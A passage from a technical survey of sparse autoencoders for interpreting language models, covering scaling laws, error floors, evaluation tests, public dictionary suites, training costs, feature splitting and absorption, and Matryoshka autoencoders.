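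| 2^24 (about 16.8 million) | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 1 billion | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| 1 trillion | 0.017 | 0.199 | 0.216 |

Going from 2^20 to 2^24 latents lowers the error from about 0.36 to 0.30, and two thirds of the remaining error is irreducible. Halving the reducible part takes about 71 times as many latents. Even the value for 2^24 is an extrapolation, because the largest dictionary never converged and could not be included in the series. The last two rows are far outside anything the team trained, but they are included because OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the results, suggests that a full map of a leading model's concepts may need billions or trillions of features.

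Allowing more latents to be active on each token lowers the error with a much smaller dictionary. At k = 128, the exponent on n steepens from −0.163 to −0.221 and the floor falls to 0.177, so the predicted error with 2^24 latents is 0.231, lower than with a billion latents at k = 32. However, there are then four times as many active latents to interpret on every token. The formula applies only while k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

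The team also trained autoencoders on smaller models of the same design as GPT-4, down to roughly a millionth of its pretraining compute. With k held at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added.

### The irreducible error

Gao and colleagues did not expect the error to have a floor. A language model's loss has one because text is partly unpredictable, but a large enough autoencoder can in principle reproduce any activation. They included a floor in the formula because it made the fit much better. They tentatively suggest that activations contain some parts with a lot of structure and others with little or none. To test data with no structure at all, they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional random noise. The error fell only as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 small, which has the same number of dimensions.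 Sixteen times as many latents would thus remove 51% of the error on GPT-2 but only 10% on noise. Over the range of sizes anyone can train, an error that falls this slowly is hard to distinguish from a constant.

The error floor is uncertain. With unlimited compute, both kinds of training should end at the same error for a given k. But the compute formula has a floor of 0.09, while the joint law's floor is 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.16 at k = 512, the largest k in the fit. At least one of these numbers must be far off. There is better evidence that a large, slowly shrinking remainder exists than for any particular estimate of its size.

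Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the remainder using public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They tried to predict the error vector x − x̂ from x with a single linear map. This would work well if the error came from missing latents. If a feature with direction d has no latent and is nearly perpendicular to the other features, projecting x onto d reproduces the missing part. About half of the error was predictable, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders.

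The other half, the unpredictable part, stayed about the same size in the middle layers of the Gemma models as dictionaries grew more than tenfold with L0 fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on this part alone, the reconstructions were worse and the latents less interpretable than for the predictable part. This fits OpenAI's idea that the remainder has less structure, at least of the kind that a sparse autoencoder can find. The unpredictable part is still not harmless noise, since both parts raised the language model's loss in proportion to their size.

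Another explanation involves curvature. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI fitted its law at only one layer of GPT-4. The paper fitted the same kind of law to 844 public autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and the exponent varied a lot between layers. For k = 50, OpenAI's law gives an exponent of 0.181. The Gemma models came within about 0.03 of that at the same relative depth, but the error fell more slowly in their middle and final layers. A measure of the curvature of each layer's activations predicted most of the variation between layers.

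With k active latents, an autoencoder can only reconstruct points in a flat region with k dimensions. If the activations lie on a surface that curves out of every such region, some error remains however well the directions fit locally. Zaher and colleagues tested this on 150 artificial surfaces. The surface's number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and its curvature was the best predictor of the error left at the largest size. Autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. The evidence for an error floor in real models is weaker, because only six of the 68 Gemma layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate one.

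Curved features also complicate the falling part of the law. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) starts with a simple case in which each feature needs one latent. A dictionary of N latents then learns the N most common features, and if the ith most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+a), the error falls as N^−a. In this case, the error follows a power law just because larger dictionaries learn rarer and rarer features.

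Now suppose features are curves or surfaces. An autoencoder can keep lowering its error on a circle, for example, by using more latents, each covering a shorter arc. If m latents reduce the error on one such feature to m^−b, and b is smaller than a, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, 16 times as many latents find 7.6 times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature behaved like this, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

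Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders have this problem. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in direction, extra latents soon stopped helping, which would leave them free to represent other features. So the smooth decline in OpenAI's error is compatible with both steady discovery of new features and many wasted latents.

### 98.2% and 10%

Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against setting the activations to zero, but the resulting loss was what one would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

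The two figures describe the same result. Setting the residual stream to zero removes everything the model has computed up to that layer, so it is an even weaker baseline than deleting a single MLP block. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model and 12.0 with the activations zeroed. Recovering 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18, which is 0.18 above the intact model's. A good language model's loss falls so slowly with compute that a gap of this size can correspond to a tenfold difference in training compute.

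Gao and colleagues proposed comparing compute because it is more informative to express the damage in terms of a model that someone could train. The comparison shows that much of what separates GPT-4 from a model trained with far less compute was missing from the reconstruction, even though it replaced the activations at only one layer, in passages of 64 tokens.

### Tests of the latents

The team also tested the latents themselves in three ways, mostly on GPT-2 small.

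The first checks for features that a good dictionary ought to contain. The team collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a product review is positive, whether a text is in French, and whether a named person is an athlete. For each task, it tried to predict the answer from one latent at a time:

p(yes) = σ(wzᵢ + b)

Here zᵢ is the latent's pre-activation, w and b are fitted to the task, and σ turns any number into a probability. The score is the cross-entropy of the best latent, averaged over the tasks, so lower is better. Predicting a probability of 50% every time would score 0.693, and the best single coordinates of GPT-4's residual stream scored 0.600. The autoencoders scored lower than that and kept improving during training, although their training did not use the tasks. In the largest dictionary, latents for these tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens.

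Larger dictionaries generally scored better, but this may be partly because they offer more candidates to choose from. The test also uses pre-activations, so a latent can score well even on inputs where TopK would set it to zero. Gao and colleagues describe the scores as noisy and dependent on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

The next test concerns explanations of when a latent fires. An explanation has high recall if it covers most of the cases where the latent fires, and high precision if the latent fires in most of the cases it covers. Earlier automated scores depended mainly on recall. OpenAI's example is a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" gets a high score, although it also covers every other use of the word. Larger dictionaries make this problem worse because their latents are more specific.

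Measuring precision with GPT-4 would have been extremely expensive, so the team used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a cheaper method that describes latents with patterns of tokens. It takes texts that activate a latent, cuts each down to the shortest ending that still produces at least half the activation, and checks which tokens can be replaced without turning the latent off. One latent's patterns had a precision of 97% and a recall of 56%. Another's had a precision of 6% and a recall of 5%, which suggests that the latent either has no simple meaning or has one that token patterns can't express. Latents were generally easier to explain in dictionaries with more latents and fewer of them active at a time.

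The team then ran GPT-2 after replacing every latent's activation with the value its patterns predicted. This test needs less compute than the version Anthropic had found too computationally demanding in 2023. In the best case, the model outperformed one that predicts each token only from the token before it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns left most of the autoencoder's reconstruction unexplained.

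The last test measures how widely a latent affects the model's output. The team removed one active latent at a time and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, at that position and later ones, for 16 positions in total. It summarised these changes as

(L1/L2)² / (number of scores)

where L1 is the sum of the absolute changes and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. If m scores change by the same amount c and the rest stay the same, L1 is mc and L2 is c√m, so the fraction is m divided by the number of scores. Removing a latent affected 10–14% of the scores by this measure, compared with 60% for a coordinate of the residual stream. Latents are clearly more selective, but 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is still about 5,000 tokens.

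The best k depends on the test. Explanations by token patterns were best with few active latents, while removing latents had narrower effects when more were active. Results on both the probe and removal tests got worse at k = 512, which is close to GPT-2's 768 dimensions and where many latents fire very often. The best design can also depend on the test. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that Matryoshka autoencoders, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, do slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts, and that this advantage grows with size.

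The evidence that GPT-4's latents are interpretable comes mainly from reading examples. OpenAI found latents for the same concept in several languages, for technical ideas such as algebraic rings, and for people and things being flawed. Most latents in GPT-2 small seemed interpretable even on randomly chosen activations, but in GPT-4 a large fraction of random activations did not fit a single meaning. OpenAI also reports that many GPT-4 features fired with no clear pattern.

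## Public dictionaries and what it takes to repeat the work

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can check the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, because both models are closed. But outsiders can try the same methods on open models, and how easily they succeed is evidence of what made the original work hard. If they succeed soon after a laboratory publishes its methods, the main barriers were probably know-how and computing power. Neel Nanda's replication succeeded this quickly in 2023, though only for a one-layer model.

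### GPT-2 and shared tools

Joseph Bloom released 12 dictionaries for GPT2-Small in February 2024, one for each layer of the model, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each has about 25,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens. Replacing the real activations at any one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the model's loss from 3.3 to at most 3.57. Bloom did the work in a training programme for AI safety researchers, with Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors.

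A week earlier, Bloom had needed 20 hours, or about $10 of graphics card time, to train 50,000 latents on 1 billion tokens. The new runs took 3 hours each, and Bloom gave much of the credit to Anthropic's ghost gradients. But those runs trained half as many latents on 30% as many tokens. That made the job 6.7 times smaller, and the time fell by the same factor. So the code was no faster, but Bloom had found that a smaller job gave similar results.

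A reader also found a bug in the ghost gradients within a day. The code computed exp(ReLU(z)) instead of exp(z). A dead latent's pre-activation z is negative, so the result was always 1 and the encoder got no gradient. Bloom later concluded that few latents had died in the later layers because the dictionaries were smaller. The dictionaries were still good, but the original explanation for their success was partly wrong.

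Newcomers no longer have to write this code. Bloom and David Chanin maintain SAE Lens, a library that trains autoencoders, loads published ones and generates pages of examples for each latent. The *GPT2-Small* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists five sets of dictionaries released between February and July 2024, one of them by OpenAI. The *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* covers all 30 layers of another small model, with 18,432 latents per layer. It uses AuxK and reports no dead latents, although these are easier to avoid in dictionaries this small.

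### Gemma Scope

In August 2024, Google DeepMind released a much larger suite, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), with more than 400 autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models. They cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and at three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Most have between 16,384 and 131,072 latents. The largest, at three layers of each of the two smaller models, have about 1 million. The whole suite has more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap.

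The team had developed JumpReLU itself, but much of the rest of its method was already public. The team subtracted a shared bias, corrected the gradients of the decoder directions, started the encoder and decoder in matching directions and raised the sparsity penalty gradually. It shuffled activations only within groups of about a million, guessing that a full shuffle would make little difference. The team didn't test this guess, but if it is right, Anthropic's repeated passes over its whole dataset were unnecessary.

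Reading the data fast enough was one of the main engineering problems. A training step with 131,072 latents on the 9-billion-parameter model takes 45 milliseconds and uses 4,096 vectors of 3,584 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, this is 59 megabytes per step, or 1.3 gigabytes per second. The researchers therefore built servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training runs. In total, they stored about 22 petabytes of activations and used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

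Gemma Scope came out only two months after OpenAI's paper, but Google DeepMind had been working on sparse autoencoders for longer than that and had far more computing power than most outsiders. Gemma Scope is therefore good evidence that a well-equipped laboratory could repeat the work up to about a million latents, but much weaker evidence that anyone else could.

### Gemma Scope 2

The successor covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both original and chat versions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe dictionaries with roughly 16,000 to 1 million latents, the largest of which decompose the residual stream at four layers of each model. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports a release date of 19 December 2025, about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than 1 trillion trained parameters in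 total.

The suite also includes models that span several layers. A cross-layer transcoder imitates the MLP blocks with sparse latents, each of which can write to its own layer and every later one. For a 26-layer model, this requires 351 blocks of decoder weights instead of 26. McDougall and colleagues kept the computation manageable with a variant of OpenAI's sparse kernels, and initialized the multi-layer models from trained single-layer ones. A penalty on frequently firing latents eliminated those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which had remained in the earlier JumpReLU dictionaries.

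For Gemma 3 1B, wider dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but their automated interpretability scores changed little. The team's post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, recommends dictionaries with 262,000 latents for most users, not the largest ones.

### Qwen and the "millions" of 2026

Two suites for Alibaba's open Qwen models followed in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. It uses TopK with OpenAI's auxiliary loss, and almost all of its dictionaries finished training with a negligible number of dead latents. The largest dictionaries have about 128,000 latents.

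In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, described another suite, for the chat versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used 14 Nvidia H20-3e cards and 5 to 9 billion tokens of public educational text. The title is easy to misread, because each dictionary has only about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The millions come from adding dictionaries together. The smallest model has 28 layers, and one dictionary of each size at three places per layer gives

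28 × 3 × (16,384 + 65,536) ≈ 6.9 million latents

Many of these may represent the same features at different layers. He and colleagues report neither how many latents were dead nor any automated interpretability scores, so the claim that the latents are interpretable is mostly an assumption. They mainly test whether latents are meaningful by strengthening one associated with refusals. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised refusals of unsafe requests in one dataset from 69% to 95%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 3% to 52%. Strengthening a random latent reduced refusals of the unsafe requests to 2%. However, the score is based only on phrases such as "I'm sorry", so incoherent text would count as compliance, and the intervention may have been strong enough to disrupt the model.

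| Suite | Released | Models | Latents per dictionary | Tokens per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | February 2024 | GPT-2 small | 25,000 | 300 million |
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | Not stated |
| *Qwen-Scope* | May 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | 32,000 to 128,000 | Not stated |
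| He and colleagues | Paper in June 2026, weights promised later | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | 16,000 to 65,000 | 5 to 9 billion |

These suites support the view that know-how and computing power were the barriers to building medium-sized dictionaries. But none of them has a dictionary anywhere near 16 or 34 million latents, so they don't repeat the hardest engineering of 2024.

### The cost of a million latents

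The largest Gemma Scope dictionaries are a good basis for an estimate because Lieberum and colleagues published most of the figures. The dictionary for the middle of Gemma 2 9B has 1,048,576 latents and was trained on 16 billion tokens. Training the dictionary takes about six operations per weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for the gradients. Running the language model takes about two operations per parameter per token, and only the first half of the model has to run.

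| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 × 1,048,576 × 3,584 | 7.5 billion |
| Training | 6 × 7.5 billion × 16 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations |
| Producing the activations | 2 × 4.5 billion × 16 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations |
| Storing the activations | 16 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes | 229 terabytes |

The six-operation rule fits the published timing. By that rule, a training step with 131,072 latents takes 23 trillion operations. The step takes 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so each chip performs 64 trillion operations per second. That is about half its maximum, close to the 50.8% the team reports. At that speed, training the million-latent dictionary would take the eight chips 16 days.

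An Nvidia H100 might manage 400 trillion useful operations per second, and at that rate it would need about 500 hours for the training and 100 hours for the activations. At an assumed $2 an hour, those 600 hours would cost roughly $1,200. That hourly price is plausible, since *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) reports a cost of less than $2 for a run of under two hours on an L40S, a less powerful card. Sparse kernels like OpenAI's could cut the training time to as little as a sixth, and producing the activations would then take slightly longer than training the autoencoder.

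Storage can cost more than either. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than producing them again. That may be true for a company with its own disks, but a small team renting cloud storage at $20 per terabyte per month would pay about $4,600 a month to store 229 terabytes, and about $200 to produce the activations again. Small teams are usually better off producing activations as they train, as Bloom did with a pool of about 500,000 tokens, following Nanda's method.

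These figures cover a single successful run. All of Gemma Scope took about 70 times as much computation, which would cost nearly $90,000 at the same price. A dictionary like OpenAI's, with 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens, would take 40 times as much training computation as the million-latent one, or about $40,000 for a model as wide as Gemma 2 9B. Some university groups could afford that, but they would also need at least 18 cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the 1.4 terabytes of weights and optimiser averages, and software to make the cards work together.

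### Costs since 2024

Medium-sized dictionaries are now cheap enough to train as a side task. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a paper about controlling how models write, used dictionaries only to help interpret its results. It trained 131,072 latents on each of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using a public recipe, 500 million tokens and one graphics card per autoencoder. By the arithmetic above, each autoencoder would take at most about eight hours on an H100, or $16. In early 2024, training 50,000 latents on GPT-2 small, a model about a sixtieth of the size, cost $10.

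Much of this saving comes from faster chips, but some comes from training on less data than Google DeepMind did, so the cheaper dictionaries are likely to miss more rare features.

GPU time also varies more than the number of operations does. In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), training a dictionary with an expansion factor of 64 on the same text took 116 A100 hours for Qwen3-1.7B and 352 for the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

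New designs may reduce the number of learned values that very large dictionaries need. Mendoza-Smith, working independently on rented GPUs, let each latent write to only a few of the model's dimensions. With seven dimensions per latent on Qwen2.5-3B, the decoder had 293 times fewer learned values and kept 84% of the ordinary autoencoder's loss recovery. At a million latents, the decoder would need about 7 million values instead of 2 billion. But the main experiments used a much smaller model, 4,096 latents and 200,000 training tokens, so the design has not been tested on very large dictionaries, where it would matter most.

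The largest projects now use more resources. Gemma Scope 2 stored about five times as much data as the original Gemma Scope, mainly because it covered more models and more kinds of dictionary.

### What still goes wrong

Testing a dictionary can now take almost as long as training it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training on 300 million tokens took about three hours on an H100, and four of the standard tests took 20 to 40 minutes each. A team that skips these tests may miss a fault. Bloom found that earlier dictionaries had looked better than they were because latents that fired on a large share of tokens helped reconstruction but meant little.

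Each new model can also bring its own problems. *Qwen-Scope* had to remove activations with extremely large values, which were most common at the first token of a text in two of the Qwen3 models. He et al. found that their larger dictionaries were less reliable than their smaller ones on attention outputs, and one at an early layer reconstructed its activations unusually poorly. A larger dictionary should do at least as well as a smaller one, so this suggests a training problem that counts of dead latents would have helped to find.

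The choice of text matters too. Gemma Scope's dictionaries performed worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates in many languages, probably because their training text was mostly English. He and colleagues trained their dictionaries on educational web pages even though they were studying chat models. Such pages contain few refusals, so they are a poor source for learning latents about refusal. For its chat models, Google DeepMind instead fine-tuned existing dictionaries on the models' own answers to users' questions.

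### Closed models

Outsiders can't get the activations of a closed model, even with more money or better software. An encoder needs those activations as input, but companies that sell access to a model usually return only text, so publishing the dictionary alone would help very little. Outsiders can't check how often Claude 3 Sonnet's bridge latent fires when a text mentions the bridge, or whether its 22 million dead latents would fire on rarer subjects. They also can't find out whether OpenAI's scaling law holds at other layers of GPT-4, which is why Zaher and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2.

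Some experiments can't be repeated even with open weights. Google DeepMind and the Qwen team trained their dictionaries on their companies' private text collections. Anyone can download and study these dictionaries, but outsiders who want to repeat the training have to use different text.

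## What larger dictionaries did not fix

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but this doesn't necessarily improve our understanding of the language model. Some concepts still have no latent, some of the extra latents split what a smaller dictionary already covered, and some general latents become less reliable as the dictionary grows.

### Concepts without a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet in the dictionary with 34 million latents, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. This fits their finding that rare concepts usually have no latent of their own.

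The 60% figure is approximate. The team checked only the five latents that fired most strongly for each concept, so it would have missed a borough's latent that ranked sixth. But the standard for a match was fairly generous. A latent described as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would have barely qualified as a match for Feynman.

In a July 2024 essay for Anthropic's monthly updates, Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, used San Francisco to estimate how many features the dictionary was missing. The dictionary had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, a full dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many latents, or more than a billion. Olah compared these rare features to dark matter because they might make up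 most of a model's features and still be too rare to find.

The estimate assumes that the model has a separate feature for each coffee shop. The model may instead identify a shop by combining features, such as those for the street and the type of business, in which case a dictionary without a coffee-shop latent isn't missing anything. Nobody has shown which is closer to the truth. Templeton and colleagues thought that they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet had. They concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

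### One latent becomes many

Many of the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent concepts that a smaller one already covered. For example, the single latent for San Francisco became eleven. This is called feature splitting, and it was already visible in the one-layer model of 2023. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64 text, a dictionary with 4,096 had three, and one with 16,384 had many more.

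Splitting can be informative. Of the three base64 latents, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encodes readable text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. The researchers suggested that small dictionaries summarise large ones, and that choosing the right size therefore matters less than it seems.

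Because of feature splitting, a larger dictionary adds fewer new concepts than latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Patrick Leask and others in which only a third of the latents represented new concepts after the dictionary doubled in size. The rest covered much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but with fewer latents active at a time.

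Sparsity can also favour latents for combinations of features. Suppose a text can be in any of 10 languages and about any of 10 topics. Twenty latents are enough to describe it, with two active at a time. A dictionary of 100 latents can have one for each pair, such as "French and medical", so that only one has to be active. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer shows that the model represents language and topic separately.

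### General latents with holes

Splitting can also damage the general latent that remains. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a four-layer model of children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on words like "she" and "girl" and on names like "Lily" and "Sue". In the dictionary with 1,000, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own latents, and the latent for female words no longer fired on either name. Judging by its strongest examples, it still seemed to detect female words, so a reader could easily miss the exceptions.

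Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption and traced it to the reward for sparsity. It arises when one feature always comes with another, as the word "short" always comes with the property of starting with S. Let s be the model's direction for "starts with S" and t its direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Ignoring everything else, the activation is s on most S words and s + t on "short". Two dictionaries can reconstruct both perfectly:

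| Directions of the two latents | Activations on most S words | Activations on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| s and (s + t)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The lower row has a smaller penalty, so training favors it even though its S latent does not activate on "short". If we write s as (1, 0) and t as (0, 1), the encoder directions (1, −1) and (0, 1.41) produce exactly the lower row's activations. Separate encoder weights, which help latents distinguish similar features, therefore also make absorption possible here. TopK has no L1 penalty, but it creates a similar incentive, because absorption frees a place among the active latents for another one.

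Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy model with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed arrangement when one feature occurred only alongside another.

They then found a real case in a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. One latent detects tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A latent for variants of "short" fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the S direction as the main latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much information about the letter. Removing it had a far larger effect on the model's ability to name the first letter than removing any other latent. When the researchers first took the S direction out of this latent, removing the rest had no significant effect.

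Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including L1 and TopK versions on two other small models. It was more common in dictionaries with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at a time. A larger dictionary can therefore have a worse latent for a general concept than a smaller dictionary does.

First letters are an extreme case, because a word's spelling never varies, while many concepts overlap only some of the time. However, the team counted a case only if the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent clearly took their place, so its figures probably underestimate this kind of absorption. The problem is most serious for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect something like deception, since the latent could fail to activate in exactly the cases that have a more specific latent.

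### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, remove much of the incentive for absorption. Bussmann and colleagues gave their main dictionary 65,536 latents and trained it to reconstruct the activations five times over, using only its first 2,048 latents, then its first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all of them. The loss adds up the errors:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

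where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. They also used an auxiliary loss for dead latents and BatchTopK to keep the activations sparse.

Suppose that the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes much later, so the smallest dictionary lacks it. That dictionary's error on "short" is 1 if the S latent fires, because only t is missing, and 2 if it doesn't, because both s and t are missing. The full dictionary reconstructs "short" perfectly in both cases, but absorption now increases the error in every smaller dictionary that lacks the latent for "short".

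On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka autoencoder and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. On average, the Matryoshka version needed one latent per first letter and the BatchTopK version needed three. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words alongside specific ones for "Lily" and "Sue". As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most of the Matryoshka design's scores improved or stayed level, while those of other designs often got worse.

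Nesting increased training time by about 50% and made reconstruction slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%. This is a good trade for most uses, and the result shows that the training objective caused much of the trouble. But the largest dictionary in these tests was tiny compared with those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will learn the same useful latents.

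### Random models and random dictionaries

Nobody can read millions of latents, so researchers judge large dictionaries mainly by automated scores. An early warning about these scores came in 2023, when researchers trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model whose weights they had shuffled. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Such latents are easy to describe and predict, even though they reveal nothing the model has learned. The researchers could make little sense of the other latents.

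Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared automated scores for trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made the random versions by replacing the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained TopK autoencoders on the activations of both versions. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder and tried to use its descriptions to tell whether examples correctly marked where each latent fires. In the smaller models, random weights scored lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed with size, and the scores overlapped for the largest model. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave every token a new random embedding, even when the same word was repeated.

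A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, and most words are rare. An autoencoder can therefore find sparse, describable latents that come from the text and not from anything the network learned. When Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activate each latent, they found a difference between trained and random models that the standard score did not show. Latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones, as one would expect if the trained models' latents represent more abstract features.

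Tests of a latent's effects, such as clamping, are better evidence than descriptions of when it fires, but some of these tests have a similar weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, but randomized parts of the autoencoder. They froze the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder directions in another. In a third, the decoder directions could learn, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

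| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | Not stated | Above 0.7 for about 30% of latents |
| Detecting a concept with one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | Not stated | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

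The version that stayed near its random start has the most striking scores, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and about 0.6 with any other direction that training moves it towards. By comparison, two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore still change these latents substantially, and their encoders were not restricted in this way. The fully random decoder was much worse at reconstructing the activations and also worse at editing facts.

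The score for detecting concepts is harder to dismiss. Among 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, and a larger dictionary makes such matches more likely. Korznikov and colleagues rightly present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders as such. A high score is informative only if a random dictionary of the same size scores much lower.

They also tested recovery of known features on harder data than Sharkey's team had used in 2022, with 32 features per dimension instead of two. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found only three features but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered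 7–9%, almost all of them common features. Every design explained about 71% of the variance, so in this experiment reconstruction quality was a poor guide to how many of the true features a dictionary had found.

### Casper's ten predictions

Even a dictionary with many gaps could be worth having if it helped people do something they couldn't do otherwise. On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper came out, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a page on a prediction market, reproduces them with his odds. After reading the paper, Casper judged that only the first three had come true:

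| Prediction, in brief | Odds | Came true? |
|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates latents and find it coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Turning hand-picked latents up or down has the expected effect | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the latents beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| Running the model through the autoencoder removes abilities absent from the autoencoder's training data | 20% | No |
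| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in that data | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Using reconstruction error to detect anomalies such as jailbreaks | 15% | No |
| Training the model against disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits, not ones suggested by the latents | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper a score of −0.74 and concluded that it had underperformed his expectations. The score is the number of predictions that came true minus the sum of his odds, 3 − 3.74. If the predictions were independent, his odds implied a 33% chance that none of the last seven would come true, so the paper was only slightly disappointing by this measure.

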